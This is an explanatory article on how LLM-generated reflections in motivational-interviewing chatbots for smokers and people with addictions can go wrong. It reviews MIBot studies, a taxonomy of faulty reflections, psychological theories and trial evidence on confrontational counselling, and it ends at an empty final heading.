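# Risks of AI-generated reflections in chatbots for people with addictions

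## Motivational interviewing and the reflections a chatbot writes

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method that helps people voice their own reasons for changing a behaviour. It grew out of addiction treatment in the 1980s and is now also used in health care and social work. Much of the skill lies in the reflection, a short statement that gives back to clients what they have just said or seem to have meant. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built chatbots that offer written reflections to people who smoke, drink or use other drugs. Early chatbots chose from prewritten sentences, while newer ones compose each sentence using a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage.

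Chatbots are attractive because they can reach more smokers. Trained counsellors are expensive and few, and most smokers are not looking for help, but a chatbot costs little to put in front of them. However, nobody reads a generated reflection before the client does. If it is wrong or sounds like an accusation, someone who was half inclined to quit might become less inclined.

### Why the client should make the argument

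Most people who need to change a habit both want to change it and want to carry on. In *Motivational Interviewing*, the method's standard textbook, Miller and Rollnick (2013) call this ambivalence and treat it as a normal step towards change. Vandaele and Daeppen (2022), in *From concepts to treatment*, quote a drinker who thinks "I should stop" and adds almost at once that "drinking helps me to relax". Daeppen, who runs an addiction unit in Lausanne, observes that the balance can shift several times a day. People tend to decide to stop when they have withdrawal symptoms and to use when they have cravings.

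Helpers who see someone on a bad path usually want to say so, an urge Miller and Rollnick call the righting reflex. They argue against acting on it because an ambivalent person already knows both sides of the argument, so when a helper argues for one side, the person tends to reply with the other ("Yes, but..."). People also come to believe what they hear themselves say, so a counsellor who argues for quitting leads the client to rehearse the case for smoking. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* links this effect of speech on belief to two older ideas in psychology: Festinger's cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding views that clash, and Bem's self-perception theory, the idea that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they say and do.

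The first step is easy to see in ordinary conversation, but the second is still a hypothesis, according to the review *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*.

Miller developed motivational interviewing after finding that the patients with drinking problems on his ward were nothing like the liars in denial that clinicians of the time described. He concluded that "denial" was often a response to the counsellor, and that a counsellor's manner can raise or lower a client's motivation. If he is right, there is no obvious reason why this should be true only of human counsellors.

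MI practitioners listen for change talk, which is what clients say in favour of changing the behaviour, and sustain talk, which is what they say in favour of keeping it. *Engagement With Motivational Interviewing and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Components* analysed the thoughts that drinkers typed into a web programme. "I need help to stop drinking" was change talk and "I look forward to drinking" was sustain talk, but reporting that somebody else wanted them to stop did not count as change talk. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* used a coding system by Amrhein with cannabis users. The system sorts statements into desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment, and scores the strength of each from +5 to −5.

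### Simple and complex reflections

A simple reflection only rephrases the client's words, while a complex reflection adds a guess about the client's feelings, values or reasoning. *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections* (Brown, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each for a client who dislikes making other people uncomfortable by smoking. The simple reflection is "You don't enjoy making people feel uncomfortable with your smoking," and the complex one is "You might be feeling self-conscious about your smoking."

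The client never mentioned feeling self-conscious, so the complex reflection is a guess. It may be right and give the client something new to think about. But the client may instead feel considerate, or resent the people who complain. Because the complex reflection goes beyond what the client said, it can take the conversation further than the simple one, but it can also be wrong.

A single inaccurate reflection does not break MI. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a guide for counsellors from the US government's substance abuse agency, teaches the complex reflection as a small test of a hypothesis. When a client says "I drink because I am lonely," the counsellor considers what "lonely" could mean (a lost spouse, trouble making friends, nothing to say at family dinners), offers the most likely meaning as a statement and waits. If the client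 carries on and expands, the guess was good. If not, the counsellor guesses again; the guide advises counsellors to "be open to being wrong". Much depends on whether the counsellor notices a wrong guess, and a chatbot has only the typed answer to go on, without a face or a tone of voice.

Two special forms of reflection matter for judging generated text. A double-sided reflection joins the client's sustain talk to their change talk, preferably with "and", and puts the change talk last. An amplified reflection overstates the sustain talk to get the client to back away from it.

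MI-consistent statements follow the method by asking open questions, reflecting what the client says or affirming what the client has done well. MI-inconsistent statements break it by giving orders, advising without permission, or confronting the client by disagreeing with, correcting, blaming, shaming or labelling them. Brown and colleagues prompted a model to check reflections about smoking for these faults and some others. A good reflection had to be a grammatical statement, not a question. It could not encourage smoking, discourage quitting, get a fact about smoking wrong, or exaggerate or understate what the client had said. The rule against exaggeration would rule out the amplified reflections that SAMHSA teaches counsellors to use, so whether a reflection is "poor" depends partly on who rates it. As a working definition, a poor reflection is a generated one that raters judge inaccurate,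 MI-inconsistent or discouraging of change. A generator's hit rate is the share of its reflections that raters accept as MI-consistent.

### How researchers score a conversation

The usual tool for scoring transcripts is the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), a manual for labelling each statement in a session. Coders cut the transcript into single thoughts and give each one a code. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to do the coding automatically, and computed three summary scores:

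- the percentage of counsellor statements that are MI-consistent;
- the ratio of reflections to questions, where a value between 1 and 2 indicates proficiency;
- the percentage of change talk, which is change talk divided by change talk plus sustain talk, leaving neutral remarks out.

A code records the type of statement a counsellor made, which is different from whether the statement was accurate. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) includes a coding example in which a client says "I just can't keep using like this." The clinician answers "You're certain you don't ever want to use heroin again" and asks if that is right. This reply is labelled a complex reflection plus question, though it claims much more than the client said. A transcript can therefore score well on MI-consistency and still contain inaccurate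 reflections.

Other measures come from the client. The readiness ruler asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how important quitting is to them, how confident they are of succeeding, and how ready they are to start. Counsellors also use it to draw out change talk. Another article titled *Motivational Interviewing* describes a routine in which the counsellor asks a client who answers "five" why the number was not lower, and any honest reply is a reason to change. Chatbot researchers mostly use the ruler to measure outcomes, with ratings taken before the conversation, straight after it and a week later. Ali and colleagues treat confidence as the main score because earlier research found it the best predictor of quitting. The CARE score measures how empathic the practitioner seemed to the client. It was first used with doctors' patients and has ten questions worth up to 5 points each, for a total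 of 0 to 50.

### Three ways to produce the words

A scripted chatbot uses only replies that people wrote in advance. Almusharraf, Rose and Selby (2020), in *Engaging Unmotivated Smokers to Move Toward Quitting*, built one and tried it on 121 smokers. Smokers answered in their own words, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) assigned each answer to one of eventually 21 reasons for or against smoking, and the chatbot returned a sentence written for that reason. A smoker who called smoking "a great way to kill some time between tasks" was told that it "provides a useful distraction for you". This chatbot also made errors. For example, the classifier filed "how it interrupts your work" under focus instead of distraction, and the reply for focus was about losing focus. But the set of possible replies was finite, so a clinician could have read all of them beforehand.

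*A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people found scripted replies generic and repetitive. It also cites an earlier trial in which 30 students liked a stress-management chatbot's questions but were dissatisfied with its prewritten reflections. In *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues, 2026), smokers similarly said they did not want sterile answers, and one felt that the user was doing the work of helping the bot. That team still used decision trees to run its own chatbot, so scripting remains in use.

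The hybrid design uses scripted questions but generates the reflections. The 2023 paper by Brown and colleagues describes several versions of MIBot, a series of smoking-cessation chatbots that the University of Toronto builds with the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health. The chatbot asked five fixed questions, beginning with what the person likes most about smoking and ending with the steps needed to change. To generate the reflections, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, by training it further on a small set of examples for this one task. Each example consisted of a question, an answer and a good reflection. Clinicians and researchers familiar with MI wrote some of the reflections; the rest were ones from earlier versions of the chatbot that raters had approved. After most reflections the chatbot asked "Did that make sense?", a rough substitute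 for the counsellor's pause. If the client said no, it thanked them for helping it improve but did not try another reflection.

By 2024 a larger model could write complex reflections from written instructions alone. Brown and colleagues told GPT-4 that a complex reflection must be a short statement that makes a plausible guess about the user's "underlying emotions, values, or chain of thought". They then used its output to fine-tune smaller models that a health service could own and keep private. In one of their training examples, a smoker says that the worst thing is having to hide it from the family, and the complex reflection is "You're feeling guilty and secretive about your smoking habit." That may well be true, but it attributes guilt to someone who had not mentioned any.

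Ali and colleagues then moved to a fully generative chatbot, in which the model writes everything, including the questions. They thought their mostly scripted approach had kept the conversation from flowing and left much of MI unused. Their first prompt to GPT-4o was three lines long and relied on what the model had already learned about MI. Engineers and clinicians then read trial conversations with either a simulated smoker or a colleague playing one, and revised the prompt at meetings every two weeks. The final version instructs the model to use complex reflections, keep replies short, give no advice without permission and never use phrases like "It sounds like". Prompts of this kind remain in use. The one in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) defines simple, complex and two-sided reflections and describes well-timed reflections as the hardest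 MI skill.

### Why no reply is guaranteed

A language model writes one word (strictly, one word or fragment) at a time. For each position it computes a score *z* for every word it knows and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(word *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The program then draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature, *T*, sets how strongly the draw favours likely words. Brown and colleagues ran their small models at a temperature of 0.6 and limited each draw to the 100 most likely words.

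Suppose a reflection begins "You want to", and at a temperature of *T* = 1 the next word is three times as likely to be "quit" as "keep". At *T* = 0.6, "quit" is about six times as likely, but "keep" would still come up about one time in seven if those were the only two options. Always choosing the most likely word would make the reply repeatable, but that word could still be wrong. Instructing the chatbot not to confront the client changes the probabilities, perhaps by a lot, but does not make any sentence impossible.

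Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If one reflection in ten is poor and errors are independent, a conversation with five reflections has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one poor reflection.

### The warning of 2024

In the ethics statement of their 2024 paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that inaccurate or inappropriate reflections can move people with addictions "even farther away from healthy behaviour change". They cited Miller and Rollnick's textbook to support this claim, but no experiment.

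In the textbook's opening chapter, Miller and Rollnick describe an exercise in which a helper tells someone why and how to make a change that the person feels two ways about. Perhaps one person in 20 finds this useful. Most feel angry, defensive or powerless, and some conclude that they don't want to change after all. These are impressions from years of teaching, with no control group. They also concern people who are being pushed to change, and the chapter does not discuss reflections that misread someone, which are a different kind of mistake.

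The Toronto researchers were less worried in 2020, when one user told Almusharraf and colleagues that the chatbot made assumptions that would leave people "combative". The researchers judged such frustration not harmful in the long term, reasoning that their audience was unmotivated anyway and that continuing to smoke does no short-term harm. Jonathan Rose is an author of both papers. The researchers did not base either judgement on measurements of what happened to the people concerned.

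The warning combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that chatbots produce poor reflections, which raters can settle by reading enough of them. The second is that a poor reflection changes something in the client, such as more sustain talk in the next reply or a lower rating on the ruler. Testing this requires comparing clients who received a poor reflection with similar clients who received a better one or none. The average change across all clients is not enough. Confidence rose on average in the week after MIBot conversations, for example, but it could still have fallen among the few people whom the chatbot badly misread.

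The third claim is that the effect lasts. If Daeppen is right that ambivalence swings within a day, a smoker who ends the chat annoyed and less keen to quit may feel differently by evening. A ruler rating taken right after the conversation doesn't distinguish that smoker from one who stays less keen for months because of the chatbot. A rating a week later is better evidence of a lasting effect, and a record of whether the person tried to quit is better still.

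## How a reflection goes wrong and why that might slow change

The prompt that Brown and colleagues wrote in 2024 for GPT-4 to check replies gives a starting list of faults. Four of its six rules are about content and forbid replies that are MI-inconsistent, favour smoking over quitting, exaggerate or understate, or contain factual errors about smoking. MI-inconsistent replies here also include those that ridicule clients, doubt their honesty or otherwise challenge their autonomy.

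The other two rules, on questions and grammar, are about form. The team told its generator to write statements because a few early reflections had come out as questions. That isn't evidence that questions do harm, and counsellors ask them routinely.

The only thing the list requires a reflection to get right about the client is the strength of their feeling, so two more faults need to be added. The first is reversing the client's meaning. In 2023, Brown and colleagues called this the most common error of their GPT-2 chatbot, which sometimes told people who wanted to quit smoking that they wanted to continue. The second is making an unfounded guess. Ali and colleagues found that an early version of their chatbot assumed too soon how much the client smoked, and the clinicians on the team asked that it let clients describe this themselves.

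An accurate reflection can also be unhelpful if it pushes the client into planning too early, or expresses such warm agreement with the reasons for smoking that it validates continued use.

### One sentence from a smoker, answered twelve ways

A client might type, "I want to stop, but it is the only thing that calms me." The table below gives invented examples of chatbot replies and client answers. The last column uses Amrhein's categories of change talk and sustain talk.

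| Kind of reply | The reply | What the client might say next | Type of talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Smoking is what calms you, and you want to stop. | I do. I'm sick of coughing every morning. | Change talk (reasons) |
| Question | Do you want to stop for your health? | Partly. | Weak change talk |
| Confrontation | It isn't the only thing. That's an excuse. | You have no idea. Nothing else works. | Sustain talk (reasons) |
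| Unasked advice | Try breathing exercises instead. | I did. I can't relax without a cigarette. | Sustain talk (ability) |
| Discouragement | Quitting would be too hard for you right now. | You're right, I probably couldn't do it. | Sustain talk (ability) |
| Exaggeration | You can't cope with anything unless you smoke. | Not anything. I got through a ten-hour flight. | Change talk (ability) |
| Factual error | Cigarettes calm you because nicotine is a sedative. | So it's like medicine. I need it. | Sustain talk (need) |
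| Bad grammar | You are want stop and calm by smoke. | What? | Neutral |
| Reversed meaning | You'd rather keep smoking, because it calms you. | No, I said I want to stop. | Change talk (desire) |
| Unfounded guess | You feel like a failure for needing cigarettes. | I never said that. | Neutral |
| Planning too early | You want to stop, so you're ready to pick a date. | Hang on, I'm not ready for that. | Sustain talk (readiness) |
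| Validating use | It makes sense to keep the one thing that calms you. | Exactly. I need it to get through the day. | Sustain talk (need) |

Two of the faulty reflections draw out change talk. A client who reads the opposite of what they meant may restate it more firmly, and one who reads an exaggeration may back away from it, as a counsellor using an amplified reflection hopes they will. But the same exaggeration could lead a more discouraged client to answer "I suppose I can't." One client's answer is therefore weak evidence about whether a fault does harm.

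### Pushing back

Reactance theory offers an explanation of why confrontation, orders and unasked advice do damage. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people whose freedom is threatened or removed become motivated to restore it. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* traces the idea across social psychology, clinical psychology and communication research. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* lists the usual effects as arguing back, disparaging the source, aggression, and changes in how attractive things seem. It also describes reactance as a mixture of hostile thoughts and anger, and a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling) of 20 studies supported this description.

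Reactance does not seem to require a person in the room, so a chatbot may provoke it even though it has little power over clients and they can close the window. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* reports that persuasive information about health risks has less of its intended effect on people who feel more reactance. It also notes that people can restore their freedom by criticizing either what they are urged to do or whoever is urging it. For a smoker, calling the chatbot an idiot may be enough to restore that freedom, and they may want to quit as much as before.

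If reactance is the mechanism, clients should push back at once, and more after an order than after the same advice given with permission. The effect should also be larger in people who resent being told what to do. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* cites one study in which angry, reactant clients did poorly with clinicians who departed from MI. If clients randomly assigned to receive orders argued no more than clients who received reflections, that would count against the theory. If they argued more but were just as ready to quit afterwards, the orders would have provoked reactance without doing harm.

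Planning too early also fits this account. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* says that persuasion can threaten people's freedom to avoid committing to any position. An ambivalent client is using that freedom, and asking for a quit date threatens it, even if the client has just said they want to stop.

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes a trial in drug treatment where this may have happened. About 28% of the clients did badly: they went on using drugs at around half their earlier rate, or reported abstinence that urine tests contradicted. Their spoken commitment to abstinence dropped when the therapist presented their assessment results. It recovered, then fell to zero in the last tenth of the session, when the therapist asked for a change plan. Miller's own manual required therapists to complete every step in a single session, whether or not the client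 was ready. These clients had entered treatment about as motivated as the rest, so the pushing may well have done some harm. But the same pattern could appear if they were never going to stop and simply went along with the therapist until asked to commit.

By its fifth question, the partly scripted MIBot had asked every smoker what steps they needed to take to make a change, even if they still sounded ambivalent. Ali and colleagues warn that planning too early can drive clients away from change, and they instructed their later chatbot to wait to begin planning until the client's sustain talk (arguments against changing) had decreased.

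### Talking oneself into smoking

According to Bem's self-perception theory, people learn what they think partly from what they say. If so, a chatbot reply that validates smoking does harm through what the client says next, rather than through reactance, since agreement doesn't make people feel pushed. A smoker who answers "Exactly, I need it to get through the day" has argued for smoking and enjoyed being understood while doing so. Vandaele and Daeppen accordingly advise clinicians to respond to sustain talk in a way that respects it but does not strengthen it.

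Their account of ambivalence suggests another way a reflection could slow change. A drug brings relief at once and harm later, so someone who decides against using it with the long term in mind may reverse that decision when relief is immediately available. A reply that dwells on how well smoking calms the client might have a little of the same effect. This goes beyond their model, which is about facing the drug itself, not reading about it.

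Self-perception theory predicts that even a pleasant reflection does harm if the client expands on it in favour of smoking, whereas a terrible one does no harm through this route if the client ignores it. To test this, researchers would have to vary the replies at random so that some clients voice more sustain talk (arguments for continuing to smoke), then measure whether those clients become less willing to quit. If they don't, that would be evidence against the theory.

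*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, by Miller and Rose, also gives a reason to doubt that talking about change causes it: chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to make someone change. Perhaps clients first decide privately, and what they say only signals that decision. If so, a reply that draws out one more sentence in favour of smoking would have little effect on whether the client quits.

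*Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* argues that people can voice change talk out of guilt or under pressure, without willingly pursuing change. A shaming reflection might lead a client to say "I need to stop" and raise the session's percentage of change talk without strengthening the client's own wish to quit.

A single reflection may also be too small to matter. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* examined sessions with 14 patients with schizophrenia. In six of the patients, it found clues to a mechanism of change, most often that they argued themselves into it. These clues mostly followed a long stretch of conversation, not one remark. The researchers could only infer what patients were thinking, and taking medication is a different problem from smoking. Still, if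 people argue themselves out of change as slowly as they argue themselves into it, one validating reply should do little harm, but a chatbot that validates smoking throughout a conversation could do a good deal.

### Losing confidence, feeling unheard and believing something false

Discouraging replies could also lower a client's confidence without causing annoyance. A client might simply accept "too hard for you right now." Albert Bandura, another psychologist, called people's belief that they can carry out a particular action self-efficacy, and the confidence rating on the readiness ruler is a rough measure of it. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2023 that poor replies might have made some smokers think they were less likely to quit. If discouraging replies have this effect, confidence should fall while the importance of quitting stays about the same. If confidence fell no further in people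 who had received a discouraging reply than in similar people who had not, that would be evidence against this explanation. The effect may well be small, because Bandura thought people judge their abilities mainly by their own successes and failures, and a smoker of 20 years has had many of both.

Reversed meanings, unfounded guesses and garbled sentences cause a different problem, because they stop the client feeling understood. Carl Rogers, on whose work MI draws, held that accurate empathy, genuineness and positive regard make people feel safe enough to explore their behaviour and change it. Miller took the idea seriously after a trial in which supervisors' rankings of nine counsellors by empathy predicted about two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. Nine counsellors is a very small sample, but the finding prompted much of the later research.

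If felt empathy matters to chatbot users too, clients the chatbot misreads should give lower CARE scores, type shorter answers and leave sooner. If they gave low scores but kept talking as openly as before and became just as ready to quit, empathy would look more like a preference than something that helps them change. The theory also predicts milder harm than the 2024 warning described, because someone who feels unheard and leaves misses help they might have had but may be no further from quitting than before the chat.

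A factual error could slow change without affecting the client emotionally. Nicotine is a stimulant, and a smoker who believes a chatbot that calls it a sedative may start to think of cigarettes as treatment. The client may still like the conversation and rate it highly. Asking clients factual questions afterwards would show whether they believed the error, and correcting it should undo the damage. This explanation fails if clients didn't believe the chatbot, or if the false belief didn't affect whether they tried to quit.

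### Why a good reflection has to risk being wrong

A chatbot could avoid most misreadings by sticking to simple reflections. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes these as a way for therapist and client to establish that they understand each other. Its prompt uses Miller and Rollnick's definition of complex reflections, which add "substantial meaning or emphasis" to what the client said. The paper's other rules for GPT-4 repeat most of the 2024 checker's list but leave out the ban on exaggerating. That ban would have been hard to apply, since a reflection that adds emphasis always risks adding too much.

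The trade-off can be put in numbers. Suppose that, compared with a simple reflection, a right guess helps the client by an amount *G*, a wrong guess costs *L*, and the guess is right with probability *p*. Guessing is better on average when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should guess only when it is more likely right than wrong. But if clients correct three in four wrong guesses, and a correction undoes all the harm, the expected harm of a wrong guess falls to a quarter. Guessing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one in five. These figures are invented, but they show how much the threshold depends on clients correcting wrong guesses.

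They also suggest choosing guesses that would do little harm if wrong. For a smoker who finds cigarettes calming, "You'd want another way to unwind" is such a guess, while "You feel like a failure" could hurt whether or not it is right.

Kumar and colleagues tried to make guesses safer by basing them on the client's earlier answers. In their example, a client who has complained of bad breath later says they would like to smoke less, and the chatbot suggests that smoking less might help with the breath. Both facts come from the client, so only the link is a guess. It may still be wrong, because people can dislike a side effect without that being why they want to change. The researchers' rating scale gave credit to a reflection that made a new assumption from the client's answers, but it didn't measure whether the assumption was true, which only the client could have confirmed.

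### When a client can put it right

A counsellor who guesses wrong about what a client means can guess again. If the client says "I never said that," the counsellor can reply "I got that wrong. What is it like for you?" and a good conversation can follow. This only works if the client objects and the person or program writing the next reply receives the objection.

The 2023 MIBot did poorly on both counts. Its check, "Did that make sense?", could miss a reversed reflection. "You'd rather keep smoking, because it calms you" makes sense as a sentence, so a client could answer yes without correcting the error. If a client did object, the chatbot didn't attempt a second reflection. The correction didn't help later either because, as Kumar and colleagues explain, the generator worked from the client's latest answer to a scripted question. In the extended version, the chatbot sometimes waited 30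 seconds after a reflection for the client to respond. If the client said nothing, it asked "Could you elaborate on what I said?", which invites the client to build on the reflection more than to dispute it.

A fully generative chatbot can do better if the model receives the whole conversation each time it writes, because it can then apologise, try another guess and avoid the mistake later. But some instructions that make its writing more natural also make a correction less likely. Ali and colleagues banned the phrase "It sounds like", and the 2024 prompt for complex reflections discouraged starting every time with "it seems like". Such phrases are tiresome when repeated, but they make clear to the client that the reflection is a guess. The prompt in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* includes a warning that ending every response with a question can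 seem mechanistic, and a reflection that ended "Is that right?" would fail under a strict reading of the rule against questions. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* takes a more sensible approach in its heroin example, where such a check is coded separately.

Clients can correct some faults much more easily than others. They know what they meant, so they can catch a reversed meaning or an unfounded guess, if they make the effort to say so. They are much less able to catch a false statement about nicotine. A client who already doubts that they can quit may take a discouraging reply as confirmation, and one whose smoking the chatbot has just validated has no reason to object.

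## Experiments that varied how human counsellors speak

The most direct way to test whether confrontation makes people more resistant to change is to randomly choose which clients a counsellor confronts. Addiction researchers could do this without inventing a bad therapy because confrontation was ordinary treatment in the United States for decades.

White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, trace confrontational counselling to a belief that people with addictions had defective characters, protected by a wall of denial that a counsellor had to break down. Synanon, a community that a former member of Alcoholics Anonymous founded in California in 1958, turned this belief into a method in which members met in groups to attack and ridicule one another. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American programmes had copied it. Hazelden, a treatment centre in Minnesota,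 put patients in a "hot seat" while the rest of the group judged them against a list of 23 traits, 22 of them defects. Hazelden began to soften this practice in the late 1970s and publicly disowned it in 1985. Even so, when Forman and colleagues surveyed treatment staff in 2001, 46% thought counsellors should confront clients more.

White and Miller reviewed four decades of trials and found no persuasive evidence that confrontation works. Most comparisons showed no clear difference. In Norway, for example, adding an encounter group to the treatment of 46 inpatients made no significant difference to their drinking six months later. Where confrontation did worse, it was often because more people dropped out. In a study by Pomerleau and colleagues, four times as many clients dropped out of a confrontational group as out of a behavioural one. In a trial that made patients watch videotapes of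 themselves drunk, 56% dropped out, compared with 10% of controls. A few trials found more serious harm. In one, judges randomly sent some drunk drivers to hear from people whose lives a drunk driver had wrecked, and among drivers with several earlier offences, those who attended reoffended more.

Miller invented MI, so he has a stake in the article's argument, which ends with a call for a moratorium on harsh confrontation. The treatments were also far more brutal than a chatbot telling a smoker "That's an excuse." Many of the trials compared whole programmes, which differed in more than tone. For example, older veterans in an empathic programme in Dallas were more than twice as likely to be abstinent after a year as those in a confrontational one, but the empathic programme also worked on their self-esteem.

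### The same feedback in two styles

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) reports an experiment that came closer to changing the style alone. The researchers randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers (24 men and 18 women) to receive a two-session check-up immediately in a confrontational style, immediately in a client-centred style, or after a wait. In the check-up, a counsellor goes through assessment results and shows clients how their drinking compares with other people's. The same counsellors delivered both styles. In the confrontational style, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged resistance as it arose. In the client-centred style, they listened, reflected and drew out the client's own concerns.

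According to *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, clients in the client-centred group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as those in the confrontational group. Resistance at the time included sustain talk. Because the groups differed only by chance and by counselling style, this is good evidence that confrontation changes what drinkers say.

The results for drinking are harder to interpret. Over the whole trial, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year, and drinkers who had the check-up at once cut down significantly more than those who were waiting for it. White and Miller report reductions of 69% for client-centred counselling and 41% for confrontation. With those reductions, someone who started at 40 drinks a week would end at about 12 after client-centred counselling and about 24 after confrontation.

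That gap would matter a great deal if it were real, but it was not statistically significant. With about 14 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least around 1.1 standard deviations, which is more than most complete treatments achieve. The trial therefore gives little evidence either way about whether style affects drinking. The people who were confronted cut their drinking by two fifths on average, so there is no sign that confrontation left them drinking more than before they came. If it did harm here, it did so by reducing the benefit of the feedback.

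### The correlation that people quote

The trial is better known for finding that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. The correlation was *r* = 0.65, which means the number of confrontations accounted for about 42% of the variation in drinking.

Counsellors decided when to confront, so the number of confrontations was not randomised. In the confrontational style, they were supposed to confront clients who resisted. A client who arrived determined to go on drinking would therefore resist more, be confronted more and drink more the following year, even if the confrontations had no effect. Coders also counted several kinds of counsellor behaviour, and the strongest correlation among several tends to be an overestimate. Even if the analysis included all 42 drinkers, the data would be compatible with any correlation from about 0.4 to 0.8.

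The link between resistance and drinking has the same weakness. Clients who resisted more were drinking more up to two years later, but they may have been people who were never going to change. The client-centred style roughly doubled the frequency of change talk, but that frequency did not predict drinking, which is awkward for the theory behind MI. Recordings of ordinary sessions offer many more cases, but they don't settle the question of cause either.

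### Switching style within a session

Researchers can also deal with differences between clients by comparing each client with themselves. In an ABAB design, the therapist alternates between two styles, using each twice. If the client's resistance rises and falls with the style, the style is probably responsible, because getting tired or warming to the therapist should move resistance in only one direction.

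In *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, Patterson and Forgatch (1985) first coded videotaped sessions. Clients were more likely to resist just after a therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to after the therapist supported them or helped them along. The researchers then ran a series of single-client ABAB experiments in which therapists deliberately increased and decreased their teaching and confronting. Noncompliance rose when therapists taught and confronted more.

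The result for teaching is more surprising, because teaching needn't be hostile. It suggests that a chatbot could provoke resistance by explaining politely and accurately what nicotine does. *A Functional-Analysis of Resistance During Parent Training Therapy* (Patterson and Chamberlain, 1994) reviews a decade of this research and reports that therapists' efforts to intervene produced immediate resistance. However, the research comes from therapy for parents who were learning to manage their children, and people may mind being told how to raise their children more than being told about nicotine.

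In *Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010), nine graduate students in clinical psychology talked with 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. The graduate students alternated between drawing out change talk and doing a functional analysis, which looks at what leads up to someone's drinking and what follows from it. They responded selectively to change talk only in the first condition, and the percentage of change talk was 1.19 standard deviations higher in that condition. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average undergraduate's percentage in the first condition would exceed about 88% of the percentages during functional analysis.

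This must be partly because people answer the question they are asked, so someone asked for reasons to cut down will give some. Functional analysis is also a respectable technique, so the experiment shows how far a clinician can raise change talk above an ordinary level, but shows little about how far a poor reply would push it below that level.

Both sets of experiments measured speech or cooperation during the session but not substance use, so they don't show whether changing what is said in a session changes substance use. CASAA's *Project ELICIT*, a University of New Mexico plan to train 140 clinicians in MI with or without extra practice in drawing out change talk, describes the evidence for the full causal chain as mostly correlational.

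An ABAB experiment also works only if the effect goes away when the therapist stops confronting. These experiments worked, which is mild evidence against lasting damage, at least to how the client talks. One confrontational reply from a chatbot might matter little if the next few were good, while repeated confrontation would keep the resistance going. But the participants in these experiments stayed for the next phase, and a chatbot user who is annoyed by the first reply may leave before the second.

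### How much a good session achieves

Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed how well motivational interviewing works for both substance use and smoking.

Cochrane's 2023 review, *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?*, covers 93 trials with 22,776 people. Clients usually met a counsellor one to four times, for about an hour each time. The table gives the difference in substance use between the groups in standard deviations. A positive number favours motivational interviewing (MI), and an asterisk marks a result compatible with no difference.

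| MI compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | no data | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.20, a randomly chosen client who received MI would be doing better than a randomly chosen client who received nothing about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Straight after treatment, the figure is about 63%. The reviewers judged 69 of the trials to be at high risk of bias and had at most moderate confidence in any of these numbers.

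Compared with no intervention, MI also made no detectable difference to readiness to change (0.05, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.22). If an hour with a trained counsellor changes readiness so little, a chatbot study would need many participants to detect the effect of one poor reflection.

The results for smoking are less encouraging. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people to quit smoking?* (2019) pools 37 trials with more than 15,000 smokers. If 100 of every 1,000 smokers would quit with no treatment, the best estimate is that 84 would quit with MI. The plausible range is 63 to 112, so the trials don't show whether MI helps, hinders or has no effect. MI did somewhat better when compared with other kinds of support, with an estimated 124 people quitting for every 100 who would quit with the other support (plausible range 91 to 169). Longer or more frequent MI seemed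 to work better than shorter MI, but the advantage disappeared when the reviewers removed the three trials at risk of bias.

### What a bad session could cost

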